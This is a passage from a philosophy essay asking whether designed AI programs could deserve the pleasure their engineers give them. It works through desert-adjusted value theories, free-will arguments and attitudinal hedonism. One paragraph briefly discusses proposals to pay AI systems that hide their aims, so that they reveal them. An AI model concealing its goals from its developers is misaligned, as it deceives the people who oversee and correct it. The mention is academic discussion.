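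The paradox itself returns if the program's graph rises above zero at its peak. On the earlier figures for Kagan's standard skyline, a program that deserves nothing has a desert value of 20 if it feels nothing and zero if it has 40 units of pleasure. Both additions should be neutral, yet the theory ranks one above the other. The remedy is to lower the peak to zero, as the sea-level and V-shaped skylines do for a being that deserves nothing. Campbell offers retributivists a similar fallback, on which deserved suffering is neutral and any mismatch is bad. Retributivists have to give up their central claim to adopt it, whereas someone who thinks that the program deserves zero can lower the peak without giving up anything she cares about.

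With Feldman's default of 100, a program that gets the 100 units it deserves is worth 200, half for the pleasure and half because the program received what it deserved. We may doubt that starting the program improves the world in this second way. Someone who makes a promise only to keep it has not made the world more just, and an engineer who creates a claim to pleasure and at once satisfies it seems to be in the same position. If that is right, adding the program with 100 units is neutral in terms of desert. Adding it at whatever lower level of pleasure makes its desert value zero is also neutral, and the contradiction follows as before.

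Feldman could insist that the addition is an improvement. Campbell objected that the corresponding move for Hitler welcomed an evil person's existence for the sake of his suffering, but nobody suffers here. Welcoming a new being that deserves happiness and gets it may be extravagant, but it isn't sadistic. Lowering the peak to zero would also work, though the program's bliss would then be worth 100 instead of 200, and creating new beings could never improve the world in terms of desert. If the program has no desert level, it has no graph or peak, and the 100 units are worth 100 because they are pleasure.

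## Whether a designer can make a mind deserving

Feldman thought that certain facts about a person could raise or lower her desert from its default level. The main ones Arrhenius reports are the pleasure or pain she has already received, her moral worthiness, her rights and legitimate claims, and her past conscientious efforts. An engineer who wanted her program to deserve its 100 units of pleasure could try to supply each of these. She could build a kind character into the program before it runs, but she couldn't give it past experiences or efforts.

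The designer would not need to give the mind every basis for desert. In *On Being Deserving*, a dissertation that Feldman supervised, McLeod (1995) rejects the idea that desert has a single basis. His theory follows the pattern of Ross's theory of duty. Each basis contributes some desert, with a certain weight, and what someone deserves overall depends on how the weights balance. A program with no past efforts might therefore still deserve a great deal because of its character, or because somebody had hurt it.

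### Pleasure and pain already received

Feldman's Haves have a weak claim to more pleasure partly because they have already had so much. If past pleasure lowers desert in this way, bliss uses up the desert that was supposed to justify it. Suppose a program deserves 100 units of pleasure over its life and receives 10 units a second. After ten seconds it deserves no more, and by the end of an hour it has received 360 times what it deserved. Even if it deserved 10,000 units, it would receive them all in under 17 minutes.

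The multiplier view also gives a lower value if desert falls as the pleasure arrives. With the earlier figures, the program's multiplier would fall steadily from 1.5 to 1 over its first ten seconds, and those 100 units would be worth 125 rather than 150.

On a fit view, we could mistakenly count the same pleasure twice. After ten seconds the program has received exactly what it deserved over its whole life and deserves nothing further. If we then compared the 100 units it has received with the zero it still deserves, we would wrongly find a surplus of 100. We should compare lifetime pleasure with lifetime desert, or future pleasure with remaining desert.

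Past pain, by contrast, raises desert, so the engineer could hurt the program first to make it deserve more pleasure afterwards. In Feldman's simplified game, inflicting 100 units of pain on a deserving player lowers the value of the world by 200 and raises the player's desert by 100. A later 100 units of pleasure are then worth 200, instead of the 50 they would be worth if the player deserved nothing more. On these figures the plan fails, because it loses 200 to gain 150. Other figures could make it succeed, but that would be a reason to distrust them, since hurting someone in order to make up for it later is not a way of doing good.

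The engineer could not make a program deserving by installing memories either. A program that started with vivid memories of years of misery would believe that it deserved compensation, but nobody would have hurt it, except to the extent that the memories themselves were painful. The same is true of an exact copy of a program that really had suffered, unless the copy counts as the same individual.

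### Desert that looks forward

Although the program has no past, it may have a future, and Feldman thought that the future could also affect what someone deserves. His paper "Desert: Reconsideration of Some Received Wisdom" argues that two entrenched assumptions about desert are false. The first is that people deserve things only because of actions for which they are responsible, and his case of the poisoned diners is evidence against it. The second is that whatever makes someone deserving must already have happened.

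McLeod reports two of Feldman's examples against the second assumption. In the first, the Make-a-Wish Foundation gives terminally ill children treats such as a trip to Disneyland. Many people feel that the children deserve these treats, and the reason may be that they are going to suffer, not that they already have. In the second, a soldier volunteers for a dangerous mission and receives an honour before he leaves, which he deserves for what he is about to do.

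A critic could look for something in the present that explains both cases. The soldier has already volunteered, which takes courage, and the children are already ill. The children's case is harder to explain this way if the illness has not yet caused any pain, although we might then think the reason for the trip is kindness rather than desert. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that not all philosophers accept Feldman's examples, and that the main worry is that they seem to permit punishing people for crimes they have not yet committed.

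If Feldman is right, a program could deserve pleasure in its first second because of pain it will feel tomorrow. It might also deserve pleasure because of good deeds it will do later. Carlson notes that Feldman counted future receipt of good and bad as relevant to desert, and believes Feldman would say the same about future efforts. An engineer who had built a reliably helpful program could then reward it in advance, but its desert would depend on whether it ever did the work. If the program stopped running as soon as its 100 units of pleasure ended, it would do no good deeds and so would never have deserved any pleasure for them.

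Smilansky (1996), in *The connection between responsibility and desert*, defends the first assumption against Feldman by distinguishing two ways in which responsibility can be a condition for desert. The case of the diners shows why some such distinction is attractive. They did nothing to earn their compensation, but it matters that the illness was not their fault. A man who knowingly ate spoiled food to win a bet would deserve much less. Responsibility can therefore affect what victims deserve even when they are not responsible for what happened to them.

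### Promises and rights

Rights and legitimate claims seem the easiest basis for desert to supply, because the engineer could promise the program its pleasure. That promise would give the program an entitlement, which differs from desert, but judging by Feldman's list, having a legitimate claim can help make someone deserving. McLeod counts entitlement among the bases of desert and also insists that people can be entitled to things they don't deserve. These views are compatible if a legitimate claim gives someone a little desert that other considerations can outweigh. For example, a cruel heir might have some claim to deserve his inheritance and still not deserve it overall.

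McLeod's examples show that a rule alone cannot make people deserve what it assigns them. If it could, a law imposing life imprisonment for traffic offences would make a careless driver deserve life in prison. A college could likewise make blond students deserve the best marks in physics by announcing that blond students would get the best marks. Requiring the rules to be just would exclude both results, but it would still allow a rule that gives every new program 100 units of pleasure, which harms nobody.

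The trouble with such a rule is that an engineer could make a program deserve any amount of bliss by promising it. If a promise of 100 units makes the program deserve 100, a promise of a million makes it deserve a million. Rawls's account of legitimate expectations does not extend to this case, because it covers people who have done what a just scheme announced it would reward, and a program in its first moment hasn't done anything. The promise may give the engineer a duty to keep her word, but it is a poor reason to think that the pleasure fits the program any better than it did before.

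### Effort and pay

The engineer can make a program diligent from the start, but it has no past effort until it has worked on a task. Philosophers find effort attractive as a basis for desert because it seems to be under our control in a way that success isn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an athlete who trains hard for years, only for the organisers to cancel the competition at the last minute. No rule entitles her to a chance to compete, but she seems to have deserved one.

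It is less clear what would count as effort in a program. If its maker has removed fatigue, boredom and any wish to do something else, it may work for a year without finding any of it hard. The legal philosopher Wojciech Sadurski, whom McLeod criticises, held that whatever makes someone deserving must be a burden to her. McLeod's counterexample is a gifted violinist who loves nothing more than playing. She may deserve admiration for her playing even though it is no burden to her.

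This is convincing about admiration, but the engineer is asking about pleasure. Joel Feinberg thought that people most basically deserve attitudes, such as approval, and deserve prizes and other treatment only as fitting ways to express those attitudes. A program's beautiful work might deserve approval without deserving 100 units of bliss. If the engineer instead made the task unpleasant, the program would plainly bear a burden, but adding the unpleasantness only to make the program deserve a reward would be like the case of the surgeon and the broken leg.

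The question has a practical side, because some writers now propose paying AI systems. In *Making Deals with Early Schemers*, Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris (2025) suggest that developers offer to pay systems with hidden aims for revealing those aims or doing useful work. Their argument depends on what both sides stand to gain, so it would apply even to a system that deserved nothing or deserved punishment.

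This difference disappears on what Henry Sidgwick called the utilitarian interpretation of desert, where saying that a man deserves a reward for a service means that rewarding him is expedient, because it encourages him and others to do the same again. Miller, in *Sidgwick and Rawls on Distributive Justice and Desert*, calls Sidgwick's incentive principle a form of "quasi-desert", a substitute that captures some of the content of the ordinary idea. This substitute captures too little for the program's case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that giving a hostage-taker half an hour of television time might be expedient, but he would not deserve it. An argument that an AI system deserves its pay would have to appeal to what the system has done or undergone, and would still apply if nobody gained from paying it.

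### Good character without good deeds

Of the possible bases for desert, moral worthiness seems the easiest for a designer to build in. She could make a program that cares about others, tells the truth and takes no pleasure in cruelty, and it would have this character before it had met anyone. Whether that makes it deserving depends on whether moral desert comes from character or from actions.

Hurka states the theory of moral desert in terms of character, so that the virtuous deserve pleasure and the vicious deserve to suffer. On this view, a program that is virtuous when it starts already deserves pleasure. Skow, in *A Solution to the Problem of Indeterminate Desert*, defends the idea that people become more deserving by doing what morality requires. He thinks of a decent person as one who always does the right thing. A new program has broken no moral requirement, but only because it has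 not yet acted, like a person who has been asleep since birth.

Campbell describes a case that separates character from conduct. Suppose that Hitler has received all the suffering he deserves, and that a machine then makes a perfect replica of him as he was near the end of his life. The replica is just as evil, wholeheartedly endorses what the original did, and would have done the same in his place, but it has not killed anyone or ordered anyone to kill. It deserves as much suffering as the original if desert depends only on character, but none if desert depends only on conduct. Campbell allows that the replica's character and its approval of the crimes might warrant some punishment, such as "a hard slap on the wrist", but he treats it as innocent of the crimes themselves.

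Most people would probably agree that the replica deserves far less punishment than Hitler did, which is a serious problem for the pure character view. Now suppose the machine replicates a woman who has spent fifty years nursing the sick. Her replica has the same kindness and the same memories but has never nursed anyone. If Hitler's replica inherits his vices but hardly any of his guilt, the nurse's replica should inherit her virtues but hardly any of her credit. A newly started program with a built-in good character is in the same position as the nurse's replica, except that it does not even resemble anyone who did the deeds.

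A defender of the character view could deny that the cases are parallel. Punishment does something terrible to the person punished, so we may want proof of actual wrongdoing before we say that anyone deserves it, while giving pleasure to someone kind carries no comparable risk. But this is a reason for caution when we are unsure what someone is like, and Campbell's case stipulates what the replica is like. Character seems to count for something in both cases, though much less than deeds.

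The conduct view has its own difficulty with new minds. Morality requires us to give others what they deserve. What I deserve therefore depends on whether I treat you as you deserve, and what you deserve depends in turn on how you treat me. Kagan argued that theories with this feature can leave it indeterminate what people deserve. Skow illustrates the argument with Frank and Stella, who love each other, and a simple theory whose only requirement is to love good people and hate bad ones. The theory doesn't determine whether they are both good or both bad. If both are good, each is right to love the other, which confirms that both are good. But if both are bad, each is wrong to love the other, which confirms that both are bad.

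Skow's solution adds requirements that don't mention desert, such as a duty to do no harm, and lets both goodness and desert vary continuously. As a simple illustration, suppose each is measured from 0 to 1, and a person's desert is the average of two scores, one for meeting the other requirements and one for how closely her love matches what its recipient deserves. If Frank and Stella love each other completely and each scores 0.8 on the other requirements, the only consistent answer is that both deserve 0.8. But if an engineer starts two programs at the same moment, with nothing to do except love each other, they have no score on the other requirements, so nothing determines how much they deserve. The engineer could not make them deserving by mutual affection alone, and would have to give them some other way to be good.

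### Manufactured agents

Suppose the program does get the chance to act, and it comforts a frightened child because an engineer built it to be kind. Does the credit belong to the program or to the engineer? In an example of McLeod's, a student who hands in an essay that her roommate wrote does not deserve the good grade. But the engineer is more like parents who teach a student to write than like the roommate, because the program, not the engineer, comforted the child. A student who writes her own essay still deserves her grade, even if she writes well because her parents taught her.

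Philosophers of free will have argued about a darker version of this case. In *Living without Free Will* (2001), Derk Pereboom imagines a man called Plum who kills a woman called White for selfish reasons. He tells the story in four ways:

1. Neuroscientists control Plum's reasoning from moment to moment, so that he reasons selfishly.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life to reason in a way that is often selfish.
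3. Plum's family and community trained him to reason in this way when he was too young to resist.
4. Plum is an ordinary man in a world where the past and the laws of nature determine everything that happens.

In each case Plum acts on his own desires and can respond to reasons. This is roughly what compatibilists, who think responsibility can coexist with determinism, usually require. Pereboom thinks that Plum is clearly not responsible in the first case, and that no difference between one case and the next could make him responsible. He concludes that Plum is not responsible in the fourth case either. The well-behaved program most resembles Plum in the second case, except that it is kind rather than selfish.

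Alfred Mele's zygote argument, from *Free Will and Luck* (2006), comes even closer. A goddess, Diana, assembles a fertilised egg atom by atom in a deterministic world. She designs it as she does because she wants a certain action to occur thirty years later, and she knows the egg will grow into a man, Ernie, who will perform that action after careful thought. If Ernie is not responsible for the action, and he does not differ in any relevant way from someone who grew from an ordinary egg in the same world, then nobody in that world is responsible for anything. Mele sets out the argument without endorsing its conclusion.

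Ernie is a better model for the program than the first Plum, because nobody interferes with him once he exists. Neuroscientists who take over an adult's mind override values he already had. Diana doesn't override any values, because there was no earlier Ernie, and neither does an engineer who gives a new program its first values. A kind program that learned how it came to be kind might be glad of it and see no reason to revise its desires. If so, its design would not be one of the alien influences that *Explaining the Geometry of Desert* rules out.

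One reply to both arguments is that an agent's responsibility does not depend on its history. Harry Frankfurt held that it depends on how a person's desires fit together now and whether he identifies with the ones he acts on, however he came to have them. On this view Ernie and the program are as responsible as anyone. Michael McKenna's "hard-line" reply to Pereboom (2008) reaches a similar result by starting with the ordinary, determined Plum. It isn't obvious that this Plum lacks responsibility, and if no difference between neighbouring cases matters, it isn't obvious that the programmed Plum lacks it either.

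McKenna's reply shows that the four cases cannot settle the dispute on their own, because one can reason through them equally well in either direction. The first case remains uncomfortable for anyone who accepts his reply. But in that case someone else controls Plum's every thought, and the program need not be like that. An engineer who gives a program a kind disposition and then leaves it alone has interfered much less.

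The examples also concern responsibility for killing or for actions in general, and credit for kindness may require less. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, Susan Wolf and Dana Nelkin have questioned whether praise and blame require the same capacities. Wolf thinks someone who could not have done otherwise may still deserve praise if she did the right thing for the right reasons. We do not think less of a friend because she could never have brought herself to betray us. If Wolf is right, a program built to be good could deserve credit for its good deeds, even if a program built to be wicked deserved no blame for its crimes. But the same article notes that minor wrongs may earn blame while minimally decent behaviour seems insufficient for praise, so a program that merely refrained from harm would earn little credit.

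### Unearned gifts in people

The objection that the program did nothing to earn its kindness also applies to human kindness. Rawls argued that we do not deserve our native endowments, and that it is problematic to say we deserve even the character that makes us work to develop them, because that character depends largely on fortunate family and social circumstances. If an unearned character cannot be a basis for desert, then a woman who owes her generosity to her genes and loving parents seems to deserve no more than the program does.

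We can therefore say that neither the program nor the woman deserves anything for being virtuous, or that virtue can make someone deserving even if she did not earn it. Or we can look for a part of human character that people create for themselves. People do work on their faults, but Rawls's point also applies to the willpower they use. A program could work on its faults too, if its maker left it with any.

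In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick chose the second option, replying that the foundations of desert need not themselves be deserved at every level. If they had to be, a sculptor would deserve praise for a statue only if she deserved her talent, and whatever earned her the talent, and so on to a time before her birth. Nobody could satisfy this condition, so it seems to misstate what desert requires rather than show that nobody deserves anything. Pojman (2001) adds that the argument from the natural lottery rules out more than its supporters want. If we are simply products of the lottery, he asks, how can the self deserve anything, including respect?

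Some readers, but not all, take Rawls to argue that nobody deserves anything. Skow mentions this reading and sets the argument aside by assuming that its conclusion is false. Miller finds Rawls's reasons for rejecting desert unclear, and says that at points they appear to rest on contestable conceptual or metaphysical claims. Even the strongest reading would leave some desert in place. McLeod argues that if nobody had free will, victims of crime and disease could still deserve compensation or care, since their deserving it never depended on their acting freely. A desert-adjusted theory could then adjust the value of pleasure for past suffering, but no longer for virtue.

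Nozick's reply defeats the complaint that the program's virtue is unearned. It does not show that every unearned trait is a basis for desert, since nobody deserves happiness for having blue eyes. If virtue is a basis for desert, that must be because of what virtue is. And if it is one in people, it is hard to see why it should matter that an engineer chose the program's character while the woman got hers by chance, though her parents may have chosen much of it. The better reason to doubt that a new program deserves much is that, as discussed with the replicas, it has not yet done anything with its character.

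### Copies of a saint

Anyone who accepts installed virtue at full value should expect designers to produce a lot of it. Human virtue is rare and takes years to form, but an engineer who had built one saintly program could copy it a million times in an afternoon. She might also build a program more virtuous than any human, one that never tired of helping or deceived itself about its motives. Under Hurka's rule that the ideal amount of pleasure is proportional to virtue, a program twice as virtuous as a human saint would deserve twice as much pleasure.

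Suppose the human saint deserves 100 units and each saintly program deserves 200. The table gives the value of a program's pleasure under the same three theories and figures as before, with 1.5 as the exponent for shortfalls in Carlson's formula.

| Program | Pleasure received | Multiplier view | Carlson's formula | Pleasure plus fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent, deserves 0 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
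| Innocent, deserves 0 | 200 | 200 | about 14 | −200 |
| Saintly, deserves 200 | 100 | 200 | −800 | 0 |
| Saintly, deserves 200 | 200 | 400 | 200 | 200 |

On the multiplier view, desert adjustment now strengthens the case for giving resources to super-beneficiaries. In the earlier example, a resource gave a program ten times as much pleasure as it gave the human saint. The program's 10 units were worth 10, and the saint's single unit was worth 1.5. If the program is saintly too, its 10 units are worth 20. An ordinary person with a few faults and a multiplier of 0.8 would have a weaker claim to the resource than either. Philosophers introduced desert partly so that pleasure would not simply go to whoever could feel the most of it, but here the being that feels the most is also the most deserving.

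The fit views limit how much pleasure each program can deserve, but not how many programs there can be, so a million saintly programs that deserve 200 units each deserve 200 million between them. These views also imply that a designer can make the world worse by making a program virtuous without giving it enough pleasure to match. On Carlson's formula, an innocent program with 100 units of pleasure adds 10 to the value of the world, while a saintly program with the same pleasure subtracts 800.

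That advice is hard to accept, and the size of the loss depends on an exponent that Persson had already criticised. But any view on which a shortfall is bad enough implies that engineers have reason not to make good minds that they cannot make happy. The conduct view avoids this problem at first, because a kind program that has not yet acted deserves little or nothing for its kindness. The problem returns if the program runs for years and behaves as its maker intended, because it will then have good deeds to its credit as well as a good character.

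## Pleasure taken in things that deserve to be enjoyed

An engineer who struggles to make a program deserve its pleasure can still choose what the program enjoys. Justicism gives her little reason to care about that choice, unless enjoying something cruel would show that the program has a bad character. The choice is central to Feldman's other desert-adjusted theory, which he called Desert-Adjusted Intrinsic Attitudinal Hedonism in *Pleasure and the good life* (Feldman, 2004). This theory adjusts the value of a pleasure for whether its object deserves to be enjoyed. It measures how good a life is for the one who lives it, so the program's 100 units of pleasure might be worth more or less than 100 to the program itself.

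### From plain to adjusted pleasure

The theory starts from attitudinal hedonism, which identifies pleasure with the attitude of being pleased about something. Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, states the unadjusted version in five clauses, which come to this:

1. Every intrinsic attitudinal pleasure is good in itself for the one who has it.
2. Every intrinsic attitudinal pain is bad in itself for the one who has it.
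3. The value of a pleasure equals its intensity.
4. The value of a pain equals minus its intensity.
5. The value of a life for the one who lives it is the sum of these values.

"Intrinsic" restricts the theory to things that someone enjoys for their own sake. If a man is pleased that his train is late only because it means he will miss a dull meeting, his pleasure about the train doesn't count, though his pleasure about missing the meeting may.

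Desert adjustment changes the third and fourth clauses so that the value of a pleasure or pain depends on what its object merits as well as on its intensity. Feldman contrasts pleasure in the suffering of innocent people with pleasure in art. If a sadist and an art lover are equally pleased, the art lover's pleasure is worth more to her than the sadist's is to him. Similarly, a massacre merits pain, so the pain of someone who grieves over it is less bad for her than an envious man's equal pain at his friend's success is for him.

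This adjustment responds to an old complaint, and Feldman counts Franz Brentano and G. E. Moore among the philosophers he wants to answer. Brentano held in the nineteenth century that a thing is good if it is correct to love it, which implies that our loves and pleasures can be correct or incorrect. Moore's example, which Heathwood discusses, is a life of perpetual indulgence in bestiality. A hedonist who doesn't adjust for desert must call this a very good life if it is pleasant enough.

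### A scale of merit

To measure merit, Heathwood suggests giving every state of affairs a number for how appropriate it is to take pleasure in it. The simplest way to calculate a pleasure's adjusted value is to multiply its intensity by this number. Berkovski (2012), in *The Possibility of Modified Hedonism*, finds a rule of this form in Aristotle, who thought that the value of a pleasure depends on the activity it accompanies. In Berkovski's version, the multiplier is above 1 for good activities, below 0 for bad ones, and from 0 to 1 for neutral ones.

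The bottom of the scale raises the same question that divided moderates from retributivists. If every pleasure is good for the person who has it, as the first clause implies, the multiplier for the worst objects can be tiny but must stay above zero. Heathwood mentions the harsher option, on which base objects have negative multipliers and enjoying them makes a life worse.

The middle of the scale matters more for designed minds, because most of the things an engineer might choose for them to enjoy are neither admirable nor vile. Many objects, such as the sound of bubble wrap popping, seem to merit neither pleasure nor pain. A multiplier of 1 would leave the value of this pleasure equal to its intensity, while a lower one would reduce its value because the object is insignificant. A multiplier of 1 seems more reasonable, since bubble wrap gives nobody a special reason to be pleased or a reason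 not to be. The dinner bought with the found banknote is similar in this respect.

Sarch (2009), in *On the Objectivity of Welfare*, a dissertation that Feldman supervised, considers Feldman's theory the most plausible of those that adjust enjoyment, but thinks it still needs a systematic account of desert. Without one, we can agree that a symphony deserves to be enjoyed more than a murder but not know whether it deserves to be enjoyed more than a football match.

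### Four designed minds

Suppose an engineer starts four programs, each with 100 units of pleasure before it has done anything. The first is pleased that innocent creatures are suffering, the second that a single pixel on a screen is blue, the third that it is itself pleased, and the fourth by a sound and elegant mathematical proof. Let the multiplier on a pleasure's value be 1.5 if its object merits pleasure and 1 if its object is neutral. If the object merits pain, the multiplier is 0.1 on a mild scale and −0.5 on a harsh one.

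| What the program enjoys | Value for the program, mild scale | Value for the program, harsh scale |
|---|---|---|
| The suffering of innocents | 10 | −50 |
| A blue pixel | 100 | 100 |
| Its own pleasure | 150 | 150 or −50 |
| A good proof | 150 | 150 |

The program that enjoys others' suffering has a poor life on either scale, although it has never hurt anyone. Its life would be no better if the engineer had invented the suffering and fed the program false reports, because the adjustment depends on what the program is pleased about, whether or not those events are real.

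Many people will think that 100 is too high a value for the program's pleasure in the pixel. Part of their discomfort may come from imagining how bored they would be. But a bored program would have less pleasure, and this one has 100 units because its maker left boredom out. Feldman makes a similar point about whether variety improves a life. Monotony matters only if it bothers someone, and the hedonist has already counted the resulting loss of pleasure. Anyone who still thinks that the pixel makes for a poor life has to give trivial objects a multiplier below 1. A multiplier of 0.2, for instance, would make the program's pleasure worth 20.

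The program that enjoys its own pleasure is the strangest of the four. It raises no special difficulty if it enjoys the pixel and is also pleased about enjoying the pixel, because the second pleasure is taken in an ordinary harmless pleasure, which a hedonist should think merits enjoyment. But the engineer might try to build a program with only one pleasure, whose object is itself. We would then need to know whether the pleasure is good before we could value it. On the harsh scale, it is worth 150 if we assume it is good and −50 if we assume it is bad, so the result confirms whichever assumption we make. Frank and Stella's love raised the same kind of problem.

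On the mild scale, the only consistent value for the pleasure is 150. If it were bad, it would be worth 10, and that positive value would make it good. One could also deny that such a pleasure is possible, since the program seems to have nothing to be pleased about until it is already pleased.

### Changing what a mind enjoys

None of these values depends on whether the pleasure was earned. Suppose one program finds the proof after a year of work and another receives it from the engineer. If both take 100 units of pleasure in the proof itself, each pleasure is worth 150. Likewise, a thief's pleasure in Mozart has its full value even if he listens on a stolen stereo. Under justicism, his pleasure might be worth less because of the theft, but this theory adjusts its value only for how much the music deserves to be enjoyed.

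Earning can matter indirectly, if it is part of what someone enjoys. The hardworking program might be pleased that it found the proof by its own efforts, and perhaps an achievement merits more pleasure than a gift. But the engineer could give the idle program the same pleasure by making it believe that it had done the work. Heathwood explains that being pleased about something requires believing it, but the belief can be false. His example is Al Gore, who for a time took delight in winning an election that he did not win. Adjusting for merit alone would not discount the idle program's pride, but a related theory in Feldman's book, which adjusts pleasure for truth, would.

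The engineer can therefore remove a discount by changing what the program enjoys. On the harsh scale, making the program enjoy proofs instead of enjoying suffering raises the value of its life from −50 to 150, with the same amount of pleasure. The program needn't work, suffer or become virtuous first. This makes the theory a weak basis for objecting to designed bliss in general, because it implies that only some designs are bad, and a designer can use it to avoid them.

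Heathwood argues that to be pleased about something for its own sake is to want it for its own sake and believe that one has it. An engineer who builds a program to enjoy proofs is then giving it a desire for proofs and the belief that it has some. If she rewrote a running program that loved its pixel, she would have to replace that desire with one she thought better, and the program could reasonably complain. She would not override any desires by designing a new program to enjoy proofs, because it would not exist yet and so would not want anything.

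It might seem too easy for the engineer to attach bliss to a worthy object. She could make a program delighted that there are infinitely many primes without enabling it to follow any proof of this. A defender of the theory could reply that the worthy object is understanding the proof, not the fact proved. This is plausible but fits awkwardly with the idea that pleasure is always an attitude towards a fact. Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out that enjoying an activity differs from being pleased that one is doing it. A woman may be pleased to be out riding, because she needs the exercise, without enjoying the ride. In the same way, a program could be pleased that it was understanding a proof without enjoying the understanding. If enjoying the understanding is what makes a mathematician's life good, the engineer would have to build a mind that can do mathematics.

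### Bliss that is not about anything

The engineer might instead give the program a steady pleasant glow that isn't about anything. On Feldman's account, a sensation is a pleasure only if whoever has it takes pleasure in the fact that he is feeling it. Heathwood considers this a strength, because it explains how a masochist can find pleasure in a burning sensation that most people would hate. But it also means that if the program takes no attitude towards its glow, it has no pleasure for merit to adjust, and its life is worth zero.

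If the program is pleased to be feeling the glow, its pleasure has an object. A harmless sensation is probably neutral, so 100 units of this pleasure would be worth 100. The program's life would then be excellent or empty depending on whether its maker had added an attitude to the feeling.

This is hard to accept, partly because people often seem to be in a good mood without being pleased about anything in particular. A woman may wake up cheerful and, when asked what she is cheerful about, truthfully answer "nothing". Feldman could say that she is pleased about something she hasn't noticed, perhaps how her body feels or how her life is going. That may be right in some cases, but the only reason to think it is always right is that the theory requires it. A program in a good mood about nothing in particular seems to have something good in its life, even if the mood has no value under this theory.

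Mason (2007), in *The Nature of Pleasure*, finds it implausible that pleasure need not have any feel. She suggests that Feldman could give the attitude a feel of its own and keep the advantages of his theory. Without this change, surprisingly, a program that felt nothing but had the attitude of being pleased about a proof could have a life worth 150. Mason's amendment would rule this out. The glow in the other program would still not count as pleasure, because on her proposal pleasure is still an attitude towards something.

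### Whether merit does the work

Most objections to the theory start from Moore's reply to John Stuart Mill's claim that some pleasures are better than others because of their quality. Moore argued that if two equally intense pleasures can differ in value, then something besides pleasure must be good or bad. Berkovski develops this into what he calls the heterogeneity objection. On the theory, the same amount of pleasure is worth more when its object is noble, so the extra value cannot come from extra pleasure. It must come from the object itself. Welfare then has two sources, and the theory is no longer hedonism.

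Suppose the engineer could give one of the four programs either 120 units of pleasure in the pixel or 100 in the proof. An ordinary hedonist would choose the pixel. On the adjusted theory, the pleasure in the pixel is worth 120 and the pleasure in the proof is worth 150, so the life with less pleasure is better. The adjusted theory therefore abandons the classical hedonist's central thought that a life gets better only by containing more pleasure or less pain.

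Feldman replies that pleasures and pains are still the only things with basic intrinsic value. Merit affects how much a pleasure is worth, but we never add it to the total as a separate item. His theory therefore differs from a pluralist one that counts both pleasure and knowledge as good. If a program proves a hundred theorems and enjoys none of them, the pluralist can say that its life has some value, while Feldman must say that it has none.

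Sarch rejects theories of this kind because he thinks a life with no pleasure or pain can still contain some welfare, for instance if it is particularly successful. This is more convincing for a person than for a program, because we imagine that a successful person cares about her projects. If she felt no satisfaction or disappointment about them, it would be less obvious that their success was good for her. A program that produces theorems and cares about nothing may have no welfare at all.

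Feldman's reply shows that pleasure has a special role in his theory, but not that pleasure alone determines what is good for someone. Derek Parfit suggested that what is good for someone may be to engage in a worthwhile activity while strongly wanting to do so, and that neither the activity nor the desire has value alone. Heathwood notes that Feldman's adjustment follows this suggestion. The result is a compromise between hedonism and the view that some things are good for us whatever we feel about them. Feldman also shows how to construct forms of hedonism equivalent to Moore's theory and to Aristotle's view that the good life is the life of virtue. He takes this as evidence of hedonism's flexibility, but a critic could equally conclude that the word "hedonism" no longer excludes much.

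The theory's name matters less than the reasons for accepting it. Someone may be a hedonist because she thinks that something can affect how well a being's life goes only if it affects what that life is like from the inside. She could not use the theory to discount the pixel program's bliss, because the program might enjoy its pixel exactly as much as another program enjoys its proof. Discounting that bliss requires an independent belief that some objects are more worth enjoying than others.

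### Value that comes from outside the pleasure

A related objection is that something's intrinsic value should depend only on what it is like in itself. If a proof outside the program's mind changes the value of the program's pleasure, then that value doesn't seem to be intrinsic.

Feldman answers by treating the object as part of the episode of pleasure. In a passage about Mill that Berkovski quotes, Feldman says this requires "a certain amount of conceptual leeway". On this view, the episode consists of the program's being pleased about the proof, so replacing the proof with the pixel would produce a different episode. Berkovski thinks this is mere stipulation. We could use the word "desk" for a desk together with the phone on it, but that wouldn't make the phone part of the desk.

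The comparison seems unfair to Feldman. A desk is the same desk without the phone, but we cannot say which attitude someone has without mentioning its object. Being pleased about a proof and being pleased about a pixel are different attitudes, just as believing that it is raining and believing that it is snowing are different beliefs. Berkovski's better point is that the object may be remote from the person who enjoys it. If a tennis fan is pleased that Roger Federer has won Wimbledon, it is odd to say that the match in London is part of the fan's pleasure. Feldman could reply that the pleasure includes its content, the thought that Federer has won, rather than the match.

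Berkovski doesn't think this objection is decisive. A hedonist could hold that a pleasure's own value depends only on its intensity, and apply the adjustment to how much the pleasure contributes to the life. A life of writing books differs in itself from a life in a machine that simulates writing them, so a life's value could still depend on what it is like in itself. This answers the worry about intrinsic value but not the heterogeneity objection, because the contribution still depends on something other than pleasure.

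### Whether a base life is bad for whoever lives it

Feldman formulated the theory and has some sympathy with it, but he did not adopt it as his account of a good life. He suspected that people who object to base pleasures are projecting their own tastes onto the people in the examples. Someone who would hate to spend her life watching a pixel imagines hating it and concludes that it must be bad for a being that loves it. He did endorse adjusting for the recipient's desert, but only when judging the value of worlds.

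Heathwood explains the intuition differently. He thinks a life of base pleasures can be high in welfare and still rank poorly on other scales, such as dignity, virtue or achievement. When we call it a bad life, we may be thinking of one of these. In *Hedonic value*, Stuart Rachels (1998) likewise argues that pleasures have value even when they are undeserved or have bad objects.

The pixel case supports this view well. The program's life can easily seem undignified, but it is hard to say how loving the pixel harms it. The program that enjoys suffering is a harder case, because our harsh judgment of it doesn't look like a matter of taste. But we may also judge it harshly because it would be dangerous if it ever gained the power to act, and because its delight insults anyone who is really suffering. These are reasons not to build it even if its life is good for it. If they explain all our disapproval,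 no adjustment for merit is needed, and each of the four programs has a life worth 100 to itself.

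## Why unearned pleasure seems to be worth less

Even someone who sees no harm in loving a blue pixel may feel uneasy about a program whose maker gives it 100 units of pleasure. The bliss seems too easily obtained to be worth much. Fit views can accommodate this feeling by discounting the pleasure's value, but they also depend on it, because few people would accept that an innocent being can have too much pleasure unless unearned bliss already troubled them. It therefore matters what provokes the feeling and whether that cause is present in the program's case.

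### Happiness without its usual causes

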